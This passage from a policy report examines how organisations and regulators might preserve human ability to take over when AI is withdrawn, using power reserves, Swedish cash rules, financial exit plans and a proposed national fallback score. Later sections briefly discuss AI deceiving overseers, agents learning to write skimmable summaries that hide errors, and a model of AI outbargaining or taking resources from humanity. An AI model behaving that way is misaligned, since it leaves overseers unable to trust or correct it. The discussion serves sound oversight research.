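PJM Interconnection runs the grid that serves 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. It estimates how much capacity it needs to limit shortages to one in ten years, then holds an auction to buy it. A power station can sell only the output that PJM expects it to deliver when the system is under most strain. In its July 2026 auction for 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day (PJM, 2026). A station with 100 megawatts of capacity rated this way would receive about $11.9 million a year on top of what it earned from selling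 electricity.

The payments total $16.4 billion and go to stations that run every day as well as to backup. Buyers' total cost differs from that figure because some have their own supply or long-term contracts. Customers ultimately pay for much of it. Utility Dive quotes an estimate by Peter Cavan, head of strategy at Unison Energy, that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. Even at the highest price its rules allowed, PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement.

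Germany's capacity reserve is closer to a crew that waits for the AI to fail. The German grid operators keep it outside the electricity market and use it if supply can't meet demand even when prices move freely (Netztransparenz, *Capacity reserve*). Pfefferer (2026), in *Einsatz von Reservekapazitäten zur Dämpfung von Preisspitzen im Strommarkt*, puts the cost of holding 1.4 gigawatts at €91 million, or about €65,000 per megawatt, and lists no electricity supplied from it. That money wasn't necessarily wasted, because the reserve is insurance against a shortage.

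Paying for a reserve doesn't guarantee that it will work. Utility Dive reported that 24% of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly offline at the peak of a winter storm in December 2022. Owners who failed to deliver faced penalties of about $1.8 billion, or 45% of that year's capacity revenue. Many contested the penalties. The federal regulator later approved a settlement that resolved the complaints, according to PJM.

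A regulator could pay plants for human fallback in the same way, but it would have trouble defining what it was buying. One megawatt can replace another if the lines can carry it, but an operator who knows one distillation column may be of little use at the next. Engineers can also leave a power station idle and check it from time to time. Plants in another German reserve, which grid operators use to adjust where electricity is generated, undergo regular test starts and runs, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Grid reserve*. Operators paid to wait at home between tests would lose the skill the regulator was paying for. Penalties for failing to take over would also have little effect if withdrawals are rare.

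There may also be nobody to pay. Sweden's grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, wanted to buy a strategic power reserve in 2025 but cancelled the tender because no bid came in below the legal price cap (*Kraftbalansen på den svenska elmarknaden*, 2025). It still expected to have enough power that winter. Raising the cap might attract an existing power station, but if a profession had lost its manual skills, higher pay would at first attract only people who still had to learn them.

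### Sweden's duty to keep cash usable

Sweden requires businesses to maintain a reserve instead of buying one at auction. About one shop purchase in ten there is in cash, down from one in four in 2010. Parliament approved a law in 2026 that requires food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed checkouts from July 1, 2026, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved*. The duty covers small purchases, and a shop is exempt if it can't keep its staff safe or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close.

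Six large banks must ensure that at most 0.3% of the population lives more than 25 km by road from a place to withdraw cash. The new law also requires these banks to let consumers deposit cash and to provide businesses with change and suitable ways to deposit their takings.

A fallback costs more per use as people use it less. *Cost of payments in Sweden*, a study by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, estimated that a cash payment cost society 13.4 kronor in 2021, compared with 4.4 kronor for a payment by card or Swish, a phone payment service. One reason, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024*, is that fixed costs such as systems and premises are spread over fewer cash payments. A plant that kept a simulator and an instructor for five operators would have the same problem.

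In Sweden, the costs fall on banks, households and the central bank, the Riksbank. The government expected its bill to raise banks' costs somewhat but to cost shops and the public finances nothing. Aino Bunge of the Riksbank (2026) said the central bank has opened new cash depots and reserve stocks of banknotes. It also advises households to keep 1,000 kronor per adult at home, enough for a week's essentials, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported.

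The banks' trade association, Svenska Bankföreningen, objects to this division. In *Bankföreningens synpunkter på Kontantutredningen* (2025), it argues that consumers would not pay the full cost of cash, that banks have no viable way to profit from it, and that the state should bear more of the cost of a service society needs. It adds that shops don't want to handle more cash but wouldn't refuse cheaper services if someone else paid. The banks would obviously gain if the state paid more, but the argument applies equally to a chemical company that has to keep operators ready for the benefit of hospitals.

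The association also doubts that cash would help much. It argues that people can't be expected to rely on cash in a crisis if most of them don't use it day to day, and it would rather develop a machine backup in the form of card payments that work offline. The government agrees that a crisis payment method must also work in normal times, which is one of its reasons for keeping cash in everyday use. For human skill, the government's approach would mean giving operators regular manual work, which is likely to maintain their competence better than an unused reserve would.

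Sweden's experience also shows that a company can meet a duty without providing much of a fallback. After the banks' jointly owned cash machine company, Bankomat, took over its own cash transport in 2025, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times between May and September, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*. The banks still met the 25 km rule, largely because they could count ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can withdraw cash, and only if the till has enough. The Riksbank wants stricter rules on which places count. A regulator of human fallback would face the same problem if it counted certificates or names on a staff list.

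The duty on shops is even easier to meet, since no authority supervises it. The Social Democrats, who supported the bill, called this part mainly normative because nearly all grocers already took cash. For the same reason, the government could expect it to cost shops nothing. A duty to retain manual skills would be cheapest at plants whose staff still have them and would cost far more once a company had dismissed its operators and removed the manual controls.

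Paying with cash takes less skill than running a control room. Most adults can still do it after years without practice, so the difficult part of keeping cash as a fallback is keeping notes, tills and transport available. The central bank can also store banknotes until people need them, which nobody can do with an operator's skill.

### Cheaper ways to stay ready

The company in the example could spend less if it accepted a longer takeover time. For example, ten of the 40 operators could practise each year in rotation, and the plant could hold one drill a year. The practised operators might not all be on shift when the AI stopped, so the unit would stay safely shut for perhaps six hours while the rest of them came in.

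Ten plants could instead share a team of eight specialists for $1 million a year, including training and travel. The team might need two days to reach a plant and learn its condition. The cheapest option is a written plan for rebuilding the skill, with manuals, recordings of experienced operators and a list of people who could teach. The table assumes that the same invented 20-day withdrawal affects one plant and that each arrangement works within its stated time.

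| Arrangement | Yearly cost per plant | Takeover time accepted | Saved in the withdrawal | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 operators practise | $1,000,000 | 30 minutes | About $20 million | 5% |
| Rotation | $400,000 | 6 hours | $19.75 million | 2% |
| Shared team | $100,000 | 2 days | $18 million | 0.6% |
| Written plan | $50,000 | 6 months | Nothing | None |

Most of the saving comes from being able to run the unit at all. Having everyone practise costs $600,000 a year more than rotation and saves at most $250,000 more per withdrawal, so the extra speed wouldn't pay for itself even if the AI failed every year. A 30-minute takeover makes sense where harm could occur in the first hours that a safe shutdown wouldn't prevent. However, the comparison makes rotation look better than it is, because some operators would go three years between periods of practice, and the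 ten who had practised recently would have to lead the rest for 20 days.

The shared team is worth far less if all ten plants lose their AI at once. It can then save $18 million at one plant while the other nine stay shut, and its break-even probability rises to 5.6%. Rotation at all ten plants would still break even at about 2%. A shared team therefore suits local faults better than a developer's withdrawal of a model that every plant uses. Bankomat's problems in 2025 show the risk of relying on one shared provider, since the same transport failure affected all the banks' customers.

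A national reserve could be large enough to help several sites at once. Svenska kraftnät's *Verksamhetsplan med investerings- och finansieringsplan 2026–2028* sets a target of about 1,000 people enrolled in civil duty for the electricity supply by the end of 2028. Civil duty is compulsory civilian service that the state can call on when it raises the national alert level. Such a scheme could spread the cost over all taxpayers, but the people enrolled would still need regular practice on the equipment they might have to run.

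A written plan would not help in a 20-day withdrawal, because the AI would be back long before anyone had learned the job. The plan becomes useful if the AI is gone for a year or more. Good records can make rebuilding quicker and cheaper than it was for Fogbank, but people still need time to learn the job. A plant that relies on a six-month plan needs six months of stock, or a supplier that doesn't depend on the same AI.

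## Can fallback competence be measured across a whole economy?

Suppose three hospitals in one city use AI to schedule treatment, check prescriptions and monitor patients' readings. Without it, each needs 100 nurses on duty to work safely. Each has 70 of its own and a contract with the same agency, which can send 30 more. The hospitals hold their drills in different months, and all three pass. If they lose their AI on the same day, they need 90 agency nurses, but the agency has only 30. Dividing the 30 equally gives each hospital 80 nurses, which is too few for any of them to work safely. Sending all 30 to one hospital gives it enough but leaves the other two with 70 each.

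In general, let nᵢ be the number of outside people that hospital i needs, and R the number in the pool. Each hospital passes alone if nᵢ ≤ R, but they all pass together only if

n₁ + n₂ + n₃ ≤ R.

A drill at one site checks only the first condition, so a government that added up the results of individual drills would count the same 30 nurses three times.

A shared reserve works much better when failures are unrelated, as with the specialists shared by ten plants. If each of the three hospitals loses its AI on 1% of days, independently of the others, two or more need the nurses at once on only about 0.03% of days. If all three lose their AI together because one provider fails, they all need the nurses on the same 1% of days. A hospital can't tell from its own drill which situation it is in, because that depends on what other hospitals buy.

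Some firms count on each other in the same way. Fallah (2024) reports in *Regulatory Wrap Episode 30* that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) observed that some firms had left services off their lists of important ones because competitors could serve their customers during an outage. That may work when one firm fails, but when an AI provider withdraws from all of them, the competitors are disrupted too.

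### Sectors that need each other

When a hospital holds a drill without AI, its electricity, water and oxygen supplies are normally still working. If the companies that provide them lost their AI at the same time, the hospital could fail even with enough nurses.

How much worse this makes things depends on how the sectors are connected. In a hypothetical chain, a power company supplies a waterworks, which supplies a chemical plant, which supplies a hospital. Each can deliver 80% of its normal service by hand when its own supplies are normal. If each needs only 80% of its usual supplies to do this, the hospital still delivers 80%. If each instead delivers 80% of what its supplies would normally allow, the losses multiply and the hospital delivers 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Separate drills at the four organisations, each run with normal supplies, would give the same results in both cases.

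Sectors can also depend on each other. Repair crews need phones and fuel to restore power, but phone networks and petrol pumps need electricity. Batteries and stored fuel can meet these needs for a while, so the order in which crews restore services may matter as much as the number of crews.

When many organisations rely on the same few technology companies, they are more likely to need their reserves at the same time. In July 2026, the British government designated the local arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that the same providers can serve thousands of firms, so one failure can spread across the system. The designations cover cloud and technology services.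 A parliamentary committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, Financial Institutions News (2026) reported, but the first list includes no company that mainly develops AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

A second AI provider is also a shared reserve. Even if a thousand firms have each shown that they can switch to it within a day, it may not have enough computing capacity for all of them to switch on the same day.

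### What adoption surveys count

Governments already collect some figures that might serve as a warning. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that 22% did at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points from the start of the year.

This figure is a poor measure of delegation, because a clinic that uses AI to draft a brochure counts the same as one that lets it decide which patients to see first. In a Census survey that February, about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any specified task, and most of the rest said it supplemented their employees. Only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of AI. The survey's definition also includes older technologies, such as voice recognition. Most American businesses therefore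 probably have little AI use to withdraw yet, but the same results could hide a few hospitals or power companies that depend heavily on AI.

Surveys that count workers instead of firms give much higher numbers. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compared three estimates. About 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work that November, and an estimated 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The note attributes the gaps partly to differences in question wording and in how much use counts as adoption.

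Firm size also matters because larger firms lead adoption, as Garcia Luna (2026) points out in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Suppose 18 of every 100 firms use AI and have 200 workers each, while the other 82 have 12 each. Then 79% of workers are at firms that use AI. Even weighting firms by their number of workers is wrong for the fallback test, since a small waterworks can matter more than a large advertising agency.

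AI adoption is a poor measure of delegation, and so is the internet data that Park and colleagues used to fit their model to school test scores. The Census Bureau could improve its survey by asking businesses which services they could still provide after three days without AI. But managers who hadn't tried working without it would be guessing, like those at the Finnish accounting firm.

### Fewer beginners

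A fall in the number of beginners could be an early sign of never-skilling, since people who never enter an occupation don't learn its work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such a fall in the records of the American payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect.

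Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

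The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, while departures fell at least as much in these jobs as in the least exposed ones. The employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. If AI is responsible, firms may be cutting the work that beginners would have learned from.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces that to about 9 points, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Demand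 for graduates may have fallen for other reasons, or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what people learn from formal education.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. It makes beginners harder to supervise and can slow their learning, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations by exposure to AI and suitability for remote work. The two rankings are very similar (correlation 0.77) because both put computer-heavy office jobs near the top.

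When Lambert and Schindler considered AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they considered both together, the link with remote work remained, but the link with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the original cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share of new hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A separate study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

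Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The 18-point gap fell only to about 15 points and remained statistically significant. They add that exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and the gap kept widening until mid-2026.

Lambert and Schindler measured the mix of junior and senior people among new hires up to 2025, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people employed at a fixed set of American firms up to June 2026. Lambert and Schindler say their findings don't rule out strong effects of AI on work. Remote work may well have started the decline and AI may have added to it later, but neither paper establishes this.

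The cause matters less for fallback competence than for employment policy, because a profession that trains fewer beginners will have fewer experts whatever the reason. But the loss builds up slowly. If an occupation with 40-year careers takes in 19% fewer people than usual each year for five years, its workforce ends up only about 2.4% smaller than it would have been. What the remaining beginners learn could easily matter more, and employment figures don't measure it. For example, a hospital might hire as many young doctors as before but train all of them with AI switched on.

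The payroll study is also designed to detect the effects of language models. The system that runs ENEOS Materials' distillation column isn't a language model, so an indicator built around office work could miss a loss of skill among the operators there.

### Exit plans in finance

Financial regulators have gone further than most in asking how long a service could be down before the outage caused serious harm. Under *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, a service is important if its disruption could endanger the firm, its insurance customers or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. The impact tolerance that Shelby describes must include a time limit. It can also specify the lowest acceptable percentage of normal capacity over a stated period, like the minimum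 service level in the fallback test.

Firms have to set these limits assuming that a disruption will happen, regardless of how likely it is, and the limits have to hold at the busiest times. The PRA counts people among the resources a service needs. It also expects a firm to consider whether several of its services share resources and could fail together. That would reveal whether two departments in the same bank are counting on the same reserve staff, but not whether two different banks are.

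The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have tested exit plans in case they lose a supplier of technology services that support critical or important functions. Under Article 28, the plans should let a firm transfer the services to another provider or bring them "in-house". A bank could bring an AI service in-house by running a similar model on its own computers, without any employee having to do the model's work. The article also requires contingency measures to keep the business going, which could include human work but don't have to.

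Contracts under DORA must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running. This helps when a bank changes supplier or a supplier leaves the market in an orderly way. It would not have helped much when the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, since a contract can't oblige a supplier to break the law.

British rules leave more room for human fallback. The PRA has no preferred form of exit after a supplier fails. A firm can bring the work back in-house, move it to another supplier or use any other method that works, and it has to identify the skills it would need. In a 2019 review of insurers that had outsourced policy administration, the PRA counted it as good practice to work out whether bringing the work back would require more staff and where they would be based. Some insurers also had plans to act together with others that used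 the same supplier.

Another good practice from that review was that some insurers' contracts would let them take over a failed supplier's employees. This gives the insurer people who know the work if those employees are clerks who handle the policies. But an AI company's engineers know how to maintain the model and probably have never handled an insurance claim. An exit plan written for human outsourcing could therefore seem adequate for an AI supplier and still provide nobody able to do the job.

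The consultancy Forvis Mazars' *How are firms meeting the March 2025 deadline* suggests a manual workaround "where plausible" for firms that depend on a key system. But Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024) reports that in 2024 the FCA found limited evidence that firms had tested their response plans, and wanted them to move from desk-based discussions to tests that produce data. Firms had until the end of March 2025 to complete the required testing, according to the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026).

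Regulators also recognise that individual firms' results don't show that the whole system is safe. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said of supervising individual institutions that "micro alone isn't enough". The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, has been testing a "systemic impact tolerance objective". Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience* describes this as a threshold beyond which authorities may have to act to prevent severe damage to the sector. Of these rules, it comes closest to a minimum service level for a whole sector. Britain's new oversight of critical technology companies also addresses risks beyond single firms, but it focuses on keeping those companies' services running and leaves each financial firm responsible for its own contingency plans.

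### A measure that regulators could build

No regulator appears to have measured human fallback competence across an economy. The design below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Measurement starts with a list of critical functions, each with a minimum service level, a permitted takeover time and a required endurance. The list should be short, because a country can't test everything. Financial firms' lists of important services would be a useful start for banking, and regulators of health, power and water would have to draw up their own.

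For each function, the regulator picks organisations at random and tests them with the AI off, using whichever shift is on duty. Participation has to be compulsory, because the hospitals least able to cope would otherwise have the most reason to stay out, like the developers who withheld tasks from METR's study. The examiners record the service delivered hour by hour and every outside person, machine and supplier the organisation used. They need to identify people individually, since the same nurse may be on one hospital's staff and on the agency list for another.

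One test per organisation is enough to estimate a sector's pass rate fairly well, but not to judge any single organisation. If 40 of 50 tested hospitals pass, the share of all hospitals that would pass is probably between 67% and 89%.

The next step is to weight each function by the harm its failure would cause. If function k has a pass rate pₖ and a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1, the national score is

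w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose 40 of 50 hospitals tested pass, as do 18 of 20 power companies and 30 of 100 payroll offices. Counting each organisation equally gives a pass rate of 52%. If hospital care instead has a weight of 0.5, power 0.4 and payroll, where a delay does less harm, 0.1, the score rises to 79% because most of the failures are in payroll.

The regulator then works out what would happen if every hospital lost its AI at once. Suppose the country has 500 hospitals, so 400 would pass if each were the only one to lose its AI. The tests show that 240 of these 400 would each need 30 agency nurses, or 7,200 in total, but agencies across the country have only 2,400, enough for 80 hospitals. Those 80 and the 160 that need no agency staff would pass, making 240 hospitals, or 48% of the total.

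| Function | Weight | Pass rate in separate tests | Pass rate if all lose AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 0.5 | 80% | 48% |
| Power supply | 0.4 | 90% | 90% |
| Payroll | 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| National score | 1.0 | 79% | 63% |

The table still treats hospitals and power companies as independent. If hospitals are spread evenly and those served by a failing power company also fail, the hospital pass rate drops to about 43% and the national score to 61%. A real calculation would also need to include backup generators and how long their fuel lasts.

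The regulator should repeat the calculation for several scenarios, such as the loss of one model, one provider or all advanced AI in one sector. Losing one provider is easier to imagine than losing all of them, and some organisations could switch to another model if it had enough spare capacity. The joint calculation can be done without switching off a country's AI, but it assumes that people and supplies would go where the regulator sends them. A live exercise in one city could test that assumption by having the three hospitals call the agency on the same morning.

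Publishing only the score would hide too much, since a country could score 63% because it has many small weaknesses or because one sector is close to collapse. But results for each hospital and power company would help attackers choose their targets. The regulator could publish results by function and region, and give each organisation its own results privately.

The weights depend on how one compares deaths, injuries and lost money, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two countries. Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures, but the weights treat it as proportional. If one hospital fails, its patients can go to the next, but if every hospital in a city fails, they have nowhere nearby to go. The score is therefore more useful for tracking one country over time, with the weights fixed in advance, than for deciding whether that country is safe.

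### What the measure would miss

During a real withdrawal of AI, people would change their behaviour in ways that a test of organisations can't reproduce. Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024), in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, include the behaviour of institutions and other participants among the ways an operational disruption can threaten financial stability. A bank that can process 80% of its normal payments by hand might still fail if all its customers try to take out their savings. Patients who hear that hospitals are struggling might stay away, or come in early for fear of being turned away later. Staff might stay at home if their children's schools close. Past disruptions can suggest plausible ranges for these reactions, but few involved AI and none affected a whole economy.

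The regulator could also leave out an important function because nobody knows that AI performs it. A hospital may order its supplies without AI while its wholesaler uses AI to decide what to stock. Asking suppliers would uncover some of these dependencies, but the regulator might discover others only when deliveries stopped.

A long withdrawal is even harder to predict from a 72-hour test. Tired staff could resign and stocks could run out, but people would also relearn skills, simplify procedures and train newcomers. An economy that did badly in the first three days might be doing better after three months, or the reverse. Functions with a low weight could also become critical. Only 30% of the payroll offices in the example can work without AI, which hardly matters in the first week. If nurses still haven't been paid after two months, some may stop coming to work, and hospitals that passed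 every test could then fail.

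## Is the loss of human fallback the right place to draw the line?

Even a regulator with good measurements would have to decide what to conclude from a failed test. Under the proposed safety line, a failure means people have delegated too much, but taken literally, that line would rule out some machines that hardly anyone wants to give up.

Engineers make some fighter aircraft unstable so that they are more agile. A computer adjusts the controls many times a second, and no pilot could keep the aircraft in the air without it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) mentions high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells too fast for any human to intervene. People have also given up many skills with little regret, and few would want telephone companies to keep switchboard operators in reserve.

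One reply is that people only need to stay able to deliver the necessary result or shut down safely, even if they can no longer use the old method. Savers and companies need to be able to sell shares at a fair price, but they can usually wait a few hours. If the trading software stopped, an exchange could close for the day while brokers arranged the most urgent sales by telephone. Trading could therefore pass the fallback test even though nobody can match the software's speed. Training can be flexible too. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that an organisation doesn't have to preserve every task from which its staff learned to check work. Simulations and exercises can replace routine work if people learn as much from them.

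This reply works less well for an aircraft in flight. A fighter pilot can eject, but airline passengers can't, so an airliner that only a computer could fly would have neither a human fallback nor a safe way to stop. A heart pacemaker has no human fallback either, since no nurse could keep a patient's heart in rhythm for years, but that doesn't make it unsafe. The patient was in danger before getting the device, whereas the passengers are in danger only because they relied on the computer. The loss of human fallback is therefore a sensible place to draw the line mainly when relying on a machine creates a new danger rather than just reducing an existing one.

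That still leaves cases like the airliner, where failures can happen too fast for people to handle. For these, Bainbridge advised installing reliable automatic protection or not building the system at all. A regulator who follows this advice accepts that the fallback can sometimes be a machine.

### Could a machine be the better reserve?

Software doesn't need practice to retain a procedure, and it may cost much less to keep ready than a crew that does. A chemical company could keep a simple program with fixed rules that holds a column at reduced output until the AI is working again. Engineers can read and test every rule in such a program, whereas a large neural network, as Wood and Rebera explain, has too many connections for anyone to trace. But a fixed program handles only the situations its programmers foresaw. On JSR's column, for instance, conventional control software still needed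 operators.

A second AI system could cope with more situations, but it is much less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the main one. In an invented example, a plant's main AI is unavailable on 1% of days, and its backup AI fails 5% of the time when needed. If the failures are unrelated, the plant has neither system on 0.05% of days. If one in five of the main AI's failures has a cause that also stops the backup, the plant has neither on 0.24% of days, almost five times as often. Making the backup perfect in every other respect would lower this only to 0.20%. A human crew that failed one time in five, but never for the same reason as the AI, would also bring it to 0.20%.

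A system and its backup can fail for the same reason, which is easy to overlook. Gan and Gan warn that a reviewer and a second model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how a small number of companies supply the large models on which many AI services depend, so two products with different names may run on the same one. Switching to a new supplier can also mean retraining a model, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff, so a backup that a company has chosen but never connected isn't ready to use.

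The reason for a withdrawal also matters. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, customers could get a replacement from another company. But suppose a government switched off a system because it had found that advanced AI from several developers was deceiving its overseers. The government would have little reason to trust another advanced AI with the work, so simple software or people would have to do it.

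People aren't automatically independent of the machine either. They often work from the same sensors, like the pilots in the 747 experiment who trusted a false airspeed reading. They can also adopt an AI's mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* discusses a study by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. When the trainees later worked without it, they reproduced the bias, although they were slightly more accurate on cases that the AI had got right. A profession that trained with one AI from the start could therefore repeat the mistakes that led people to switch it off.

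### Can people judge work they cannot do?

An AI that keeps running but performs badly may do more harm than one that stops. Some people would therefore rather invest in the ability to oversee AI and let the ability to do the work lapse. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically either experts in the work itself or specialists trained to detect AI failures. The specialists might never have done the work themselves.

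People can judge some kinds of work without being able to do it. A patient can tell whether a new hip hurts, and a manager who has never set a valve can see from a laboratory report that a product is impure. Wood and Rebera give a military example, in which a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy combatant but misses a moral reason not to attack. An officer could recognise that reason without being able to identify targets as well as the software does.

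Work is harder to judge when its consequences appear late or the mistake is an omission. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and questions how long such a lawyer would still notice a strategic omission. A contract missing an important clause can seem fine until there is a dispute.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can properly review them. The overseer gets tired of approving one request after another and stops reading closely. Because the agent also does the work, the overseer gets less practice at looking for evidence and solving problems, and gradually becomes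 worse at spotting errors. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make its errors even harder to catch.

The early steps fit Bainbridge's observations about monitoring, and software developers have reported losing concentration while supervising agents. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which can't separate lost skill from changes in patients or attention, and they present the training loop as a possibility. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* also makes some of the best-known evidence on learning less certain by reanalyzing Bastani and colleagues' experiment with high school students. Students who had used an unrestricted chatbot still scored lower on the later exam, but the difference was no longer statistically significant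 once the analysis accounted for having only 44 classrooms.

Being able to do a job doesn't guarantee good oversight of it. The World Economic Forum's article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made errors around 55% of the time, even though they could fly the plane themselves and had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

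The same article goes too far when it concludes that oversight stops being a safeguard once overseers can't do the work unaided. The patient and the officer are counterexamples. But practice is probably one of the best ways to learn to recognise mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise calls for deliberate investment in training. An organisation whose staff can no longer do the work has good reason to check whether they can still supervise it.

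An organisation can test whether its staff still catch the AI's errors by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many they find. Gan and Gan would also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. They would test staff with and without their usual automated checker, because good results with the checker can hide how poorly staff do without it. In their simulation, organisations decide how much practice to pay for, and those with a better checker pay for less. The organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The organisation with the strongest checker detects 99.3% while the checker works and only 21.5% when it first fails.

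These figures come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they don't predict how a real organisation would do. But they show that an organisation can plan sensibly, take all the harm from errors into account when deciding, and still end up with very little human competence in reserve. A plant needs tests with deliberate errors to find out whether staff would notice that its AI had gone wrong, and a manual drill to find out whether they could run the unit after switching the AI off.

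### Able to take over but not free to

A workforce could pass both tests and still never take the work back, because its members may lack the authority to do so. A bank's loan officers, for example, may be able to assess an application but not be allowed to overrule the software. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. As the World Economic Forum's article explains, regulators accept human review only if the reviewer has the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A drill can test authority as well as skill if it begins when an ordinary shift worker decides to switch the AI off, rather than when a manager announces that it is off.

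Coordination is harder to test. Suppose ten insurers would each gain $1 million a year if they all took claims decisions back from AI, but any insurer that did so alone would lose $5 million to its rivals. No insurer would go first, even if all their staff could still handle claims. A government could order all ten to act at once, and staff who had kept the skill could carry out the order. But their skill gives the government no reason to issue the order, and it would be even less likely to do so if the people who profit from the AI influenced its decisions.

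Supporters of the line can reply that fallback competence reduces what people have to put up with from an AI or its supplier. Sienicki and Sienicki make a version of this argument when they say that independent backups make it easier to interrupt an AI. The chemical unit in the earlier cost example earned $1.1 million a day with AI and $1 million with a practised crew. If the crew can take over, the supplier can charge up to $100,000 a day, because above that the company would do better without the AI. If the only alternative is to shut the unit, the supplier can charge up to $1.1 million.

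But if a better AI raises earnings to $5 million a day, the supplier can charge up to $4 million. The crew guarantees the company its old $1 million but none of the gain. Mohseni (2026) makes the same point about humanity as a whole in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*: bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed.

If cooperation breaks down, humanity could be left with less than it had before AI. In Mohseni's model, people lose part of their former standard of living. Retained skills would probably reduce that loss. But people could also lose land, energy and materials to the AI, and farmers who know how to grow wheat without AI couldn't do so without land.

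In the model, two kinds of leverage can keep people as well off as before, even if the AI doesn't care about them. The AI may depend on human labour, institutions or infrastructure, or people may be able to impose large losses on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to stop depending on people, and fallback competence can't restore that dependence. It can make people more willing to carry out a threat to switch the AI off, but it doesn't increase what the AI would lose.

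Mohseni derives how large that loss must be. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that no longer needs people or cares about them would prefer leaving them more than a tenth to a breakdown in cooperation only if it would lose more than a tenth of its potential output in the breakdown. If people can destroy 20 units of output, they have enough leverage over an AI that can produce 100 units (20%), but not over one that can produce 1,000 (2%).

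This result depends on the AI becoming independent of people, which Mohseni assumes rather than proves. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, people may retain their leverage. Mohseni also cites Barnett's counterargument that an AI with no need for people has less reason to harm them. And if AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. A practised crew helps a great deal in bargaining with a supplier, but much less against an AI that can take the resources the crew would need.

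### When people come to need more

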